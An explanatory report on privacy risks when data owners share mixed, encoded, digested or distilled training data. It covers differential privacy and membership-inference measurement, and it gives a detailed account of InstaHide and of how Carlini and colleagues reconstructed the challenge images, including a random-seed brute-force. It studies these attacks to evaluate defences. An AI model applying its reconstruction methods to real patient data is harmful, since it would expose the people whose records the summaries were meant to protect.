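# Privacy risks of sharing mixed, encoded or distilled training data

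## What is shared in place of raw data, and what can leak

A model trained on one hospital's scans reflects that hospital's scanners, imaging protocol and patient population. Pooling scans from several hospitals would fix this, but privacy regulation and institutional policy usually prevent it, as Butt, Feng and Tian explain in *CANAL* (2026). A clinic that rents a cloud service to train its model has the same problem, since it must send its training data off site. One response is to share a summary, meaning any transformed or condensed version of a dataset that its owner hands over in place of the raw records. The recipient trains on the summary, and the owner hopes nobody can work back from it to the patients.

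Data owners make summaries in four main ways. One is mixing, in which the owner takes a weighted sum of two or more images, pixel by pixel, and usually combines their labels in the same proportions. This technique is called mixup, and InstaHide, a scheme from 2020, builds on it. The owner sends the mixed images to the cloud company that trains the model, releases them to the public, or, in a scheme called FedMix, shares them with the other participants in the training.

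To encode data, the owner passes each record through a secret function, such as a neural network with private weights, and releases the outputs. Instance encoding is the general term for any change to the training examples, including mixing, that still lets an ordinary learning algorithm train on them. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues study the case where the owner publishes the encoded set.

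A digest is a compact vector that the data owner makes by extracting features from several records and averaging them, sometimes with added random noise. *FedDig* (Hsu, Chang and Chen, 2022) uses digests in federated learning, where each site trains on its own data and sends model updates to a central server. Its server also stores each site's digests and uses them if the site drops out.

In dataset distillation, the owner computes a small synthetic dataset that trains a model almost as well as the full dataset, and shares it with downstream users. For example, *Low-Level Dataset Distillation for Medical Image Enhancement* (2025) proposes giving these users distilled medical images while the patients' own images stay with the owner.

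In all four cases the raw record stays with its holder. That is a weak reason to expect such sharing to be safe, though it is much of why people do. As Butt and colleagues write, "Sharing features is not, by itself, sharing privately." The intermediate features of a network that outlines organs or lesions still encode the anatomy of particular patients, and other researchers have rebuilt recognisable images from features of this kind.

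### What an attacker may try to learn

An attacker has the summary and usually more. They may know the method that produced it, and they often have auxiliary data, meaning their own data that resemble the private records. Attacks range from recovering whole scans to answering a single yes-or-no question about the private records.

The most damaging result is reconstruction, the recovery of a close copy of an original record. The next is attribute inference, in which an attacker who already knows part of a record, such as a patient's age and postcode, works out a missing sensitive field. In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and tries to learn only whether it was in the dataset. Even this can be harmful. If the dataset consists of patients with a certain infection, membership reveals the diagnosis. In a distinguishing attack, the attacker aims to learn the least. The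 attacker names two candidate datasets that differ in one record, the owner secretly picks one and releases its summary, and the attacker has to tell which one it was.

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) defines these goals as games, as cryptographers do. In the membership and distinguishing games, a challenger flips a coin to choose between two datasets and runs the algorithm on the chosen one, and the attacker guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. The games concern a trained model, but the proofs treat the training algorithm as a black box, so a procedure that produces a summary can replace it.

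Among these attacks, the hardest to carry out are the easiest to prevent. An attacker who can reconstruct a record can also read its attributes, tell that it was in the dataset, and tell which of two datasets held it. Preventing reconstruction therefore rules out only the most ambitious attack, and Carlini and colleagues call it "arguably the weakest form of privacy that could be expected". Preventing every distinguishing attack also rules out the others.

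An attacker who can reconstruct records from a release can also guess which of two candidate records was in the data. Suppose the attacker can recover a record to within an error η with probability γ, where γ is at least one half. Given two candidates more than 2η apart, the attacker runs the reconstruction and picks the one closer to the result. A result within η of the true record cannot also be within η of the other, so each successful reconstruction gives a correct answer. Salem and colleagues show that the attacker's advantage is at least 2α(γ − ½), where α is the smallest chance, over all possible true records, that a randomly drawn alternative lies more than 2η away. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.99, the advantage is about 0.79, so the attacker is right roughly nine times in ten.

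Two exceptions matter in practice. The first is that resistance to attack in the usual membership game does not imply resistance in the reconstruction game, as Salem and colleagues prove. This is because the membership game draws its records at random and so measures the average risk, while the reconstruction game gives the attacker every record in the dataset except one. A summary that resists membership tests on typical records may therefore still allow a well-informed attacker to rebuild an unusual one. The second exception is property inference, in which the attacker wants a fact about the whole dataset, such as the proportion of women in it. Even complete resistance to distinguishing attacks does not hide such facts.

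### Visual obscurity and small size

Many claims that image summaries protect privacy rest on how the summaries look. *MedForge* (2025), a proposal for building medical models the way open-source software is built, notes that distillation blurs the distinctive features of the original images and infers that this "alleviates the potential patient information leakage". *Low-Level Dataset Distillation for Medical Image Enhancement* makes the stronger claim that sharing only the distilled set ensures privacy, and it points to pictures of the distilled images as support. But the same passage says the set retains "valuable patient-specific information".

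An encoded image can look like noise and still contain all the information in the original, so appearance is a poor test of privacy. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 10, 200, 30 and 90, and the owner releases them in the order third, first, fourth, second, which gives 30, 10, 90, 200. Anyone who knows the rule can put the pixels back and recover the original exactly. The same is true of a scan of 256 by 256 pixels, even though the shuffled version looks like static. Keeping the rule secret gives little protection if the owner applies it to every image. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so positions whose values rise and fall together across many released images were probably neighbours. A handful of originals matched to their shuffled versions would also reveal most of the rule.

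Unlike shuffling, mixing and distilling discard information, but it is hard to know whether they discard the part that identifies someone, and people cannot judge this by eye. Raynal, Achanta and Humbert (2020), in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, tried to turn visual inspection into a numerical test. They combined mixing with noise, local shuffling, blurring and other distortions, and asked 24 people to name the dog breed or the object in 49 distorted pictures each. They then looked for the image-quality scores that best matched what people could recognise, and set a threshold above which a picture would count as private.

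Further tests by Raynal and colleagues show how much the privacy score can overstate protection. A standard deblurring filter lowered the score of blurred and mixed images by 43% on average, taking it below the threshold. They also tested a neural network trained on labelled images that had been distorted in the same way. With ten classes to choose from, it was right 73% of the time on clear images and 67% on coarsely pixelated ones. Combining mixing with pixelation, shuffling or noise reduced its accuracy to between 19% and 23%, against 10% for random guessing. These combinations do protect against this particular network, which was trained to classify images, but the test did not measure what an attack designed to separate the blended images would recover. Raynal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure loss of image quality "and not the degree of privacy as such".

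A small dataset can also be mistaken for a private one. Data minimisation is the legal principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data its purpose requires, and a hospital that replaces 100,000 scans with 500 synthetic images has reduced what it shares. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reviews machine-learning techniques that minimise data, and places distillation among those that reduce the volume of exposed data but carry no formal guarantee against inference from the distilled examples unless the designer builds in an explicit privacy constraint. Dropping records lowers the risk for the population as a whole but does not protect the people whose records, or traces of them, remain.

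Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, deleted as many individual entries as they could from a dataset while keeping a classifier close to its original accuracy. For 11,162 bank customers, they needed only 18.75% of the data if they accepted a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% if they accepted a 5% drop. But the deleted entries were often predictable from the remaining ones. In a set of handwritten digits, they recovered the missing parts of the digits using averages and correlations from separate public data. They conclude that the legal requirement to minimise data does not reliably reduce the risk of reconstruction or re-identification, though minimisation algorithms that take privacy into account from the start achieve a better trade-off.

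The two goals can conflict. Staab and colleagues observe that training with the strongest available privacy guarantee takes more data to reach a given accuracy, which gives an organisation a reason to collect more.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the procedure that produces a release. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome, regardless of how the release looks or how large it is. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, introduce the concept by explaining why earlier attempts to protect data failed.

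Let A be a randomised procedure, X and X′ any two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record, and O any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if in every such case

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one record may change the probability of an output, to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The parameter δ (delta) is a small upper limit on the probability that the guarantee fails. Neighbouring datasets may be defined as differing by one record added or removed, or by one record replaced with another, and *A glossary of differential privacy terms* stresses that this choice determines what the guarantee protects. If a patient contributed twelve scans and neighbouring datasets differ by one scan, the guarantee covers each scan but is much weaker for the patient.

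Owners usually obtain the guarantee by adding random noise large enough to mask the greatest change that one record could make. The definition implies that several releases from the same data have a weaker combined guarantee, which the owner can calculate. It also implies that an output keeps its guarantee whatever anyone does with it afterwards, provided they do not go back to the original data. Specialists call this immunity to post-processing. A model trained only on a differentially private summary therefore has the same guarantee as the summary.

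Differential privacy limits what someone can learn about a person from that person's presence in the data, but not what they can infer from general knowledge. If a release reveals that a certain pattern in the retina goes with high blood pressure, anyone can apply that finding to a patient with the pattern, even one who was never in the dataset. This distinction helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Salem and colleagues prove that resistance to distinguishing attacks carries over to attribute inference, while Staab and colleagues warn that differential privacy's guarantee about membership does not translate into protection against someone inferring patients' attributes. The proof concerns the extra success an attacker has because a record was in the training data, which an attacker who relies on correlations in the population does not need.

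The strength of a differential privacy guarantee also depends on its parameters, and checking them takes some expertise. The US standards institute NIST published official advice on this in March 2025, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Most summaries come without such a guarantee, so researchers attack them and report how often the attack works. For membership inference, the obvious measure is accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this average can hide serious harm to a few people. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about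 every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the second is useless to an attacker, while the first seriously violates the privacy of the users it identifies.

They recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Suppose a test contains 10,000 patients whose scans were in the dataset and 10,000 whose scans were not. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly flags ten patients as members. If it also correctly flags 100 members, its true-positive rate is 1%, and 100 of the 110 patients it flags are members. If every other patient counts as a guess of "not a member", its overall accuracy is 50.45%, barely better than chance, and a hospital that looked only at that figure would conclude that the attack had failed.

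The allowed false-positive rate has to be small because outsiders normally outnumber members. If the same attack were run on a city of a million people, 10,000 of them members, it would wrongly flag about 990 outsiders along with 100 members. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag nearly 50,000 outsiders, and being flagged would be very weak evidence of membership.

How dangerous an attack looks depends on how its success is measured. A simple and widely used attack calls a record a member if the model makes an unusually small error on it. Carlini and colleagues ran it against an image classifier and got an accuracy of 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Among the 1% of records that it rated most likely to be members, it was right 48% of the time. Their own attack trains many models, some with the target record and some without, and checks which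 group's errors on that record are closer to the attacked model's error. At low false-positive rates, it found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. Resistance to an old attack is therefore poor evidence of safety, because the next attack may be much better.

Differential privacy limits this measure directly. If O in the definition is the set of releases that lead the attacker to say "member", the inequality becomes true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ. The table gives this limit and the best possible score in the distinguishing game for several values of ε, treating δ as negligible. The best possible score follows from a bound that Salem and colleagues quote.

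| ε | Most correct answers possible in the distinguishing game | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | practically no limit |

Butt and colleagues describe single-digit values of ε as the usual operating range, but the limits in the table vary widely across that range. The limits hold even against an attacker who knows every other record, and a real attacker who knows less may be far less successful. Still, at ε = 8 the theorem alone guarantees very little, so the evidence for safety again comes mostly from experiments.

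### The summary and the model trained on it

An experiment can test whether the released summary leaks or whether a model trained on it leaks. Staab and colleagues separate the two by what the attacker can access. In their example, a hospital prepares patient data and sends them to a cloud provider, which trains a model to predict disease. One attacker obtains the prepared data before training, and another has access only to the finished model. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' instance-encoding setting is of the first kind, with access to the encoded dataset before training.

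If a model trained only on the summary leaks private information, the summary leaks it too, because anyone who holds the summary can train that model themselves. But a model that resists attacks does not show that the summary is safe, because training discards much of what was in the data. For example, an owner could "encode" scans by leaving them unchanged, publish them, and then train a model so carefully that no membership attack on it succeeds, even though every scan is already public.

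Whether leakage from the summary or from the model trained on it matters depends on who receives each. A company that distils its data internally and publishes only the resulting model has to consider leakage from the model. A hospital that sends digests to a server, or posts distilled scans for other researchers to download, has exposed the summary itself, so a membership test on the final classifier cannot show that the patients are safe.

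## Mixing images: how InstaHide works and what it promised

Mixup began as a way to train more accurate classifiers and had nothing to do with privacy. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training a neural network on blends of two examples instead of the examples themselves. Given images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, the blend is

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with label ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

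where λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. A blend of 60% bird and 40% aeroplane gets the label "0.6 bird, 0.4 aeroplane". Training on such blends pushes the network to change its predictions gradually between one example and the next, and makes it less prone to memorise.

Zhang and colleagues found that mixup cut the error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Blending three or more images brought no further gain. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million larger photographs, the best results came from weights usually close to 0 or 1. At one setting they used there, about two thirds of blends give a single image more than 90% of the weight, which improves training but hides almost nothing.

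In *SGD on Random Mixtures*, Lee, Lee and colleagues used blending as a privacy measure. They assumed that an attacker might break into the cloud service and see everything the training algorithm receives, so the data owner sends only random mixtures of the training examples and keeps the mixing weights secret. Their experiments combined between 8 and 128 images per mixture. With 128, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 90.4% on handwritten digits and from 69.0% to 31.5% on CIFAR-10. The evidence for privacy was thin. Lee and colleagues observed that mixtures of 128 images are almost indistinguishable "at least to human eyes", and remarked that random mixtures satisfy differential privacy under mild assumptions. That claim belongs with the provable methods described later in this report.

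### Why plain mixing was not enough

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can often undo plain mixup with simple arithmetic. The attack uses the inner product of two images, which is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. If the pixel values are centred on zero, two unrelated images have an inner product close to zero because positive and negative terms cancel, while an image's inner product with itself is a large positive number.

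Suppose an owner blends one private image with k − 1 images from a public collection of N. An attacker can take the inner product of the blend with each public image in turn. The public images used in the blend stand out, and the attacker subtracts them to leave the private image. This takes time proportional to N × k, whereas trying every combination of public images would take about N^(k−1) steps. The attack works when k³ is much smaller than the number of pixel values. For k = 4 and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, k³ is 64 and there are 3,072 pixel values.

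Blending private images only with one another does not protect them if each appears in several blends. Two blends that share an image have an unusually large inner product, so an attacker can group blends that share an image and average each group to recover that image. Huang and colleagues found no attack when each private image appears in only one blend with other private images, but training on such a fixed set reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20%.

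### The InstaHide procedure

InstaHide adds a random sign flip to every pixel, which defeats the inner-product test because the terms of the sum cancel even when the two images match. One version mixes private images only with one another. The version Huang and colleagues consider more secure also uses public images, and works as follows.

1. The owner builds a public pool by cropping random patches from ImageNet photographs and discarding those with too little detail. The owner also rescales all pixel values so that they lie on both sides of zero.
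2. For each encoding, the owner takes two private images and k − 2 images from the public pool. Huang and colleagues recommend k between 4 and 6.
3. The owner draws k random weights that sum to one. In their experiments no weight could exceed 0.65, so that no image dominated, and the two private images together had to receive at least 0.3.
4. The owner adds up the weighted images, pixel by pixel.
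5. For every pixel value separately, the owner tosses a fair coin and reverses the sign if it lands heads.
6. The owner mixes the labels of the two private images using their weights. The public images contribute no label.

In symbols, the released image is

x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are private, the p's are public, σ is a list of random +1s and −1s called the mask, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.

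With k = 4, a pixel might have values of 0.5 and −0.2 in the two private images and 0.1 and −0.6 in the two public images. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.10, and the owner releases either 0.10 or −0.10 with equal probability. If the private images show a bird and an aeroplane, the label is 0.4 for bird and 0.3 for aeroplane.

The owner repeats this process with new partners, weights and signs in every epoch (one pass of the training algorithm through the data). Huang and colleagues call these random choices a "one-time secret key" because the owner never reuses them. Training for 50 epochs on 100 private images thus produces 5,000 encodings. Each contains two private images, so every private image appears in about 100 encodings.

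By default, the finished model also takes encoded images as input. To classify a new photograph, the user encodes it about ten times and averages the predictions. Encoding test images makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet accuracy was 72.6% with encoded test images and 1.4% with plain ones.

### The accuracy it kept

InstaHide's main attraction was that it had little effect on training time or accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' results, training took less than 5% longer, and accuracy stayed within a few points of ordinary training.

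| Test accuracy (%) | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Differentially private training | 98.1 | 72.0 | – | – |
| InstaHide, private images only, k = 4 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| InstaHide with public images, k = 4 | 98.1 | 90.3 | 72.8 | – |
| InstaHide with public images, k = 6 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 72.1 | – |

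The differentially private figures come from a 2019 study that started with a model already trained on labelled public images and added noise to each training update. On CIFAR-10, that method lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy, while InstaHide lost about five. Huang and colleagues also tried adding random noise directly to the images. As they increased the noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 94% to about 10%, while InstaHide with a comparable amount of mixing stayed above 90%.

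These comparisons measure accuracy but not protection, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy's guarantee is a theorem while InstaHide's is a conjecture. They argued, however, that differential privacy limits only what the trained model reveals, not what the updates in federated learning reveal. Other researchers had recovered private inputs from such updates.

### The security argument

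In the slides for their Bell Labs Prize presentation, *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) promise that the encryption "Reveals nothing* about data". The asterisk marks a qualification that anyone who wants to violate privacy must solve a computationally difficult problem, as with the encryption behind online shopping. The several arguments for this claim are not equally strong.

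The argument's first step, which is sound, reduces the safety of the whole training process to the safety of the encodings. An attacker with every encoding and the model at each step could repeat the training and compute everything the participants and the server exchange, so it is enough to show that the encodings are safe.

The obvious way for an attacker with one encoding to find out what went into it is to try every set of k − 2 images from the N public ones, which takes N^(k−2) attempts, or every possible mask, which takes 2^d attempts for an image with d pixel values. With ten million public images, trying every set takes 10¹⁴ attempts when k = 4 and 10²⁸ when k = 6. The number of possible masks is enormous for any real image. Huang and colleagues conjectured that nobody can do much better.

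They supported the conjecture with a hard problem called k-vector subset sum. Someone publishes N vectors (lists of numbers), secretly picks k of them and announces their sum, and the task is to work out which k they picked. Other researchers had proved that this takes at least min(2^Ω(d), N^Ω(k)) steps, where Ω(k) is an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. Their proof is for vectors over a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around like hours on a clock. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponentially long to solve. An InstaHide attacker seems to face an even harder problem, since two of the images are not public.

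The exponent k − 2 does not follow from the theorem. In the simplest version of the problem, with single numbers in place of vectors, known algorithms need only about N^(k/2) steps, far fewer than trying all N^k combinations. The running time that Huang and colleagues quoted was therefore a guess about the best attack. After the first successful attack, described in the next section, they replaced it with a far weaker conjecture, that the running time grows faster than the cube of the number of private images.

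An attacker who could tell which encodings share a private image could combine them, as with plain mixup. Huang and colleagues conjectured that identifying such encodings is also hard. As evidence, they encoded ten images 400 times each and computed seven statistics for every encoding: the average pixel value, the spread of pixel values, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, and the values at four random positions. They compared each image's encodings with the others' using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The average p-values lay between 0.37 and 0.76, so the test found no significant difference, and they concluded that the distributions are "indistinguishable".

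Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, objects to the word "indistinguishable". In cryptography it means that no efficient attacker, using any method, can tell two distributions apart noticeably better than by guessing. Seven statistics cannot establish that. They also don't capture how the pattern across thousands of pixels in one encoding compares with the pattern in another, which is what an attacker would look at. Two photographs can have the same average brightness and spread and still be easy to tell apart.

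### Worst cases and ordinary photographs

A worst-case hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that quickly solves every instance of a problem, but it allows algorithms that quickly solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. As Carlini puts it, the theorem shows that there is some dataset InstaHide would protect. This doesn't assure a hospital that its own dataset would be protected. Differential privacy's guarantee, by contrast, has to hold for all datasets.

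Plain mixup shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy for real images. Finding which public images went into a blend is also a subset-sum problem, so the same theorem could be quoted in mixup's defence. Yet the inner-product test solves it in time proportional to N, because photographs are nearly independent of one another, unlike the vectors in hard instances of subset sum. Any extra security InstaHide has must therefore come from the sign flips. Huang and colleagues concede that "images are not worst-case vectors" and that an attack would have to exploit this. They tried several attacks of their own, which mostly failed, and took that as support for InstaHide's security.

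Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) examined the gap mathematically in *On InstaHide, Phase Retrieval, and Sparse Matrix Factorization*. They compared InstaHide to phase retrieval, the problem of finding unknown weights from the sizes, but not the signs, of certain weighted sums. Phase retrieval is NP-hard without assumptions about the data, so no efficient general method is believed to exist, but efficient methods for random Gaussian data have existed for years.

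Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for InstaHide, assuming that all the images consist of independent Gaussian values. A single encoding of private images reveals nothing useful, because a huge number of different image pairs would produce it equally well, but many encodings together reveal the originals. With n private images mixed two at a time, on the order of n^(4/3) encodings are enough to recover some of the private images exactly, apart from their signs. As n grows, this becomes a vanishingly small share of the roughly n²/2 possible pairs. *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (2020) shows that on the order of n log n encodings are enough to recover all the private images.

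Neither theorem applies directly to photographs, because both assume Gaussian images, which look like static. Photographs have smooth regions and edges that might make an attacker's work easier. The proof by Chen and colleagues also does not rule out that mixing more than two private images at a time could force an attacker to collect a number of encodings that grows steeply with the number of images mixed.

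### What a random sign hides

The idea for the sign flips comes from the one-time pad, an unbreakable form of encryption. If every pixel were either +1 or −1, flipping each sign at random would produce a random sequence unrelated to the original. But real pixel values also vary in magnitude, which flipping the sign doesn't change.

Randomly flipping the signs therefore reveals exactly as much as publishing the absolute values. Anyone who receives the flipped image can drop the signs, and anyone who receives the absolute values can attach random signs to get an image with the same distribution as the one InstaHide releases. In the example above, the recipient learns from either −0.10 or 0.10 that the mixed value had size 0.10. Huang and colleagues note this equivalence themselves, and Chen and colleagues rely on it.

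Carlini flipped the signs in a picture of a cat, which made it look like noise, then took absolute values and got a picture that is clearly still a cat. Because the picture survives the sign flips, a network can probably still learn from InstaHide images. Mixing the images and losing the signs both hide some information, but the static-like appearance adds no protection.

### TextHide and the public challenge

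Words cannot be blended like pixels, so *TextHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) mixes encoded sentences instead. The language model BERT first turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The owner then mixes several lists with random weights and flips signs using a mask from a fixed pool. With four sentences per mixture and 256 masks, average accuracy on a standard set of language tasks fell by 1.9%, and mixing in public text lowered it by a further 2.5%. The loss was much larger on the smallest dataset, where accuracy fell from 72.0% to 65.2%, and to 54.4% with public text. *TextHide* tested privacy by searching a collection of grammar examples for the sentence whose list was closest to a released one. The search found the right sentence 99% of the time for unprotected lists, 11% after mixing alone and never after the sign flips. However, it compared flipped lists with unflipped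 ones without first taking absolute values. Reusing masks also means that TextHide reveals at least as much as releasing absolute values would, because lists with the same mask keep their signs relative to each other.

Carlini's broadest complaint about InstaHide is that the paper calls the method private without defining what an attacker must be unable to learn, so nobody could prove the claim wrong. The InstaHide Challenge, posted by Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), provided something to test. Entrants received 5,000 encodings made from 100 undisclosed private images, with 50 encodings for each. Every encoding mixed two private images with four public ones from ImageNet, so k was 6, the strongest setting Huang, Song and colleagues recommended. The images were in colour and measured 32 by 32 pixels. In October 2020 the organisers added the mixed labels.

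Entrants had to submit a recovered image for every encoding, along with their code and its running time. The organisers ranked entries by structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look. They compared each recovered image with the closer of the two private images mixed into the encoding. The challenge released the encodings themselves, which gave attackers more than they would see in federated learning. An attacker would have the same access if a clinic sent encoded scans to a cloud company. Carlini and colleagues soon recovered the private images from the released encodings.

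## Recovering the originals from mixed images

Each private image in the InstaHide Challenge appears in about 100 of the 5,000 encodings, but the images mixed with it, the weights and the sign flips differ every time. Carlini and colleagues solved the challenge by working out which encodings share a private image, then combining those encodings so that the other images mostly cancelled out.

They began by taking the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the random signs and loses nothing.

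### Grouping the encodings

Anyone who knows how InstaHide works can run it on their own images. Carlini and colleagues made a large set of encodings from public photographs and trained a neural network to tell whether two encodings shared a private image. The network was right on 91% of new pairs.

That accuracy would not be enough by itself. Each encoding in the challenge shares a private image with about 200 of the other 4,999. If the network is wrong on 9% of the pairs that share an image and 9% of the pairs that don't, it finds about 180 of the 200 true matches but also reports about 430 false ones. To deal with this, Carlini and colleagues started a group from one encoding and then, several times, added the encoding with the highest total similarity to the group so far. An encoding that resembles one member by accident is unlikely to resemble the others too. They grew a group from each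 of the 5,000 encodings, sorted these overlapping groups into 100 clusters, and kept one group from each cluster to represent one private image.

A second network, trained to compare an encoding with four members of a group at once, raised accuracy to 96%. The task is easier with four examples of the same hidden image.

To finish the grouping, Carlini and colleagues used a regularity in InstaHide's code. In every epoch the program shuffles the private images twice and pairs up the two lists, so each image appears exactly twice per epoch, or 100 times in 50 epochs. They therefore looked for the assignment of encodings to groups with the best total similarity in which every encoding belongs to exactly two groups and all groups have the same size. This is a min-cost flow problem, for which standard algorithms exist. Their preliminary tests suggested that a less regular pairing would not have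 stopped the attack.

### Recovering the pixels

InstaHide mixes the labels with the same weights as the private images, so the attackers could read most of the weights from the mixed labels. When both private images belong to the same class, the label gives only the sum of their two weights, and the attackers split it evenly.

Suppose for a moment that InstaHide did not flip any signs. For a given pixel position, each encoding then provides one equation:

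b = λ₁aᵢ + λ₂aⱼ + noise.

Here b is the pixel in the encoding, aᵢ and aⱼ are the unknown pixels of its two private images, and the noise is the contribution of the four public images. The challenge provides 5,000 such equations for 100 unknowns. Least squares finds the 100 values that minimize the total squared noise. This works because the public images differ between encodings and raise the pixel's value about as often as they lower it. Averaging 100 such independent contributions makes them about ten times smaller.

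The sign flips complicate this, because the attacker does not know whether a value of 0.1 was originally 0.1 or −0.1. Carlini and colleagues therefore used gradient descent. They started from a guess at the private images and adjusted it step by step to reduce the noise needed to explain the encodings. Where either sign was possible, they chose the sign that needed less noise.

The recovered pictures had the right shapes but the wrong colours. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021) blame the formula that Carlini and colleagues minimised, which treats the absolute value of a blend as if it were a blend of absolute values. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and pixels of −0.8 and 1, the absolute value of the blend is 0.1, while the blend of absolute values is 0.7. *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* treats the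 same formula as a probable typo. Carlini and colleagues corrected the colours with a tiny network of 73 parameters. They trained it by running the attack on their own images and comparing the results with the originals.

### Why mixing in more images helps the attacker

Carlini and colleagues' main attack on InstaHide never identifies the public images in a blend and only requires that they average out. It therefore avoids searching through combinations of images. InstaHide's designers had expected a larger k, the number of images in each blend, to be safer because it would add combinations to that search.

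Suppose the public images have 0.7 of the total weight, share it equally, and have pixel values that vary independently around zero. The combined contribution of four public images then varies 0.35 times as much as a single image would, and that of 98 only 0.07 times as much. With 98, the public part is therefore close to a flat grey, and the private images stand out. The contribution also comes closer to the bell-shaped noise that least squares handles best. Carlini and colleagues report that their reconstructions improve as k grows, and that even a k above 100 would not protect the images. The effect is small at the settings people would use in practice. When Luo and colleagues raised k from 4 to 6, a modified version of Carlini's attack performed about the same, and their own attack became slightly weaker.

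This argument applies only to public images. Mixing in more private images makes it harder to work out which encodings share which images. Theorists later studied this problem.

### Quality and cost

Carlini and colleagues recovered all 100 private images and describe the results as nearly identical to the originals, but InstaHide's designers saw blurred areas and shifted colours. Two versions of the attack scored 0.79 and 0.90 on structural similarity, the challenge's own measure, where 1 means identical. The attack also worked without adjustment on encodings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. All of these images measured 32 by 32 pixels.

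Training the first network took about 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and an attacker can reuse that network for other images of the same size. The rest of the attack took about two GPU hours and two hours on an ordinary processor. Carlini estimates that renting the hardware would cost less than $20.

### A separate flaw in the random numbers

Carlini and colleagues broke the challenge a second way, by exploiting a mistake in the code, which reveals little about InstaHide as a method. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who learns the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. InstaHide's code used a standard generator that is not meant for security and had only 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion. Checking a seed took about 0.1 milliseconds, so trying all of them took 120 processor hours, or just over an hour on 100 processors.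 Carlini puts the cost at about $4.

The seed revealed which images went into each encoding, their weights and every sign flip. With the signs restored, ordinary least squares was enough to reconstruct the images, with a structural similarity score of 0.98. An attacker who also had the public images could subtract them and recover the private images exactly. Carlini and colleagues ran this attack only after finishing the main one, and used its output to check their earlier reconstructions because the organisers had not published the originals.

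A secure random number generator fixes the flaw. InstaHide could also have avoided it by releasing absolute values, since there would have been no signs to restore.

### The Bell Labs Prize and the designers' replies

In December 2020 InstaHide won second place and $50,000 in the Bell Labs Prize, which had 208 entries (Schultz, 2020, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*). Carlini called the award "a grave error". His team had sent InstaHide's designers a draft of the attack on 3 November and, five days later, a solution to the challenge based on the random number flaw. He first criticised the designers for not withdrawing their entry, but two days later added that they had told the prize committee about the attack and that the committee had made the award with full knowledge of it. Carlini praised the paper's experiments and code but objected to the scheme itself, and to its designers continuing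 to promote it after it failed.

InstaHide's designers made four arguments in its defence. The first was that their aims had been modest. Sanjeev Arora, the senior member of the team, wrote that "InstaHide was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", and that an attack needing several hours on powerful computers to recover 100 images was not yet cost-effective. His colleague Zhao Song told Schultz that "A secure system is not something that you can break or not break", and that what matters is how quickly someone can break it and what the consequences are.

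Carlini replies that the original paper never mentioned such a limited aim. He also points out that when researchers first broke DES, a widely used encryption standard, the machine alone cost $250,000, and cryptographers still began replacing it. By comparison, $20 is a very low barrier. The designers do have a point about scale, because the attack compares every pair of encodings, so a dataset 100 times larger requires 10,000 times as many comparisons.

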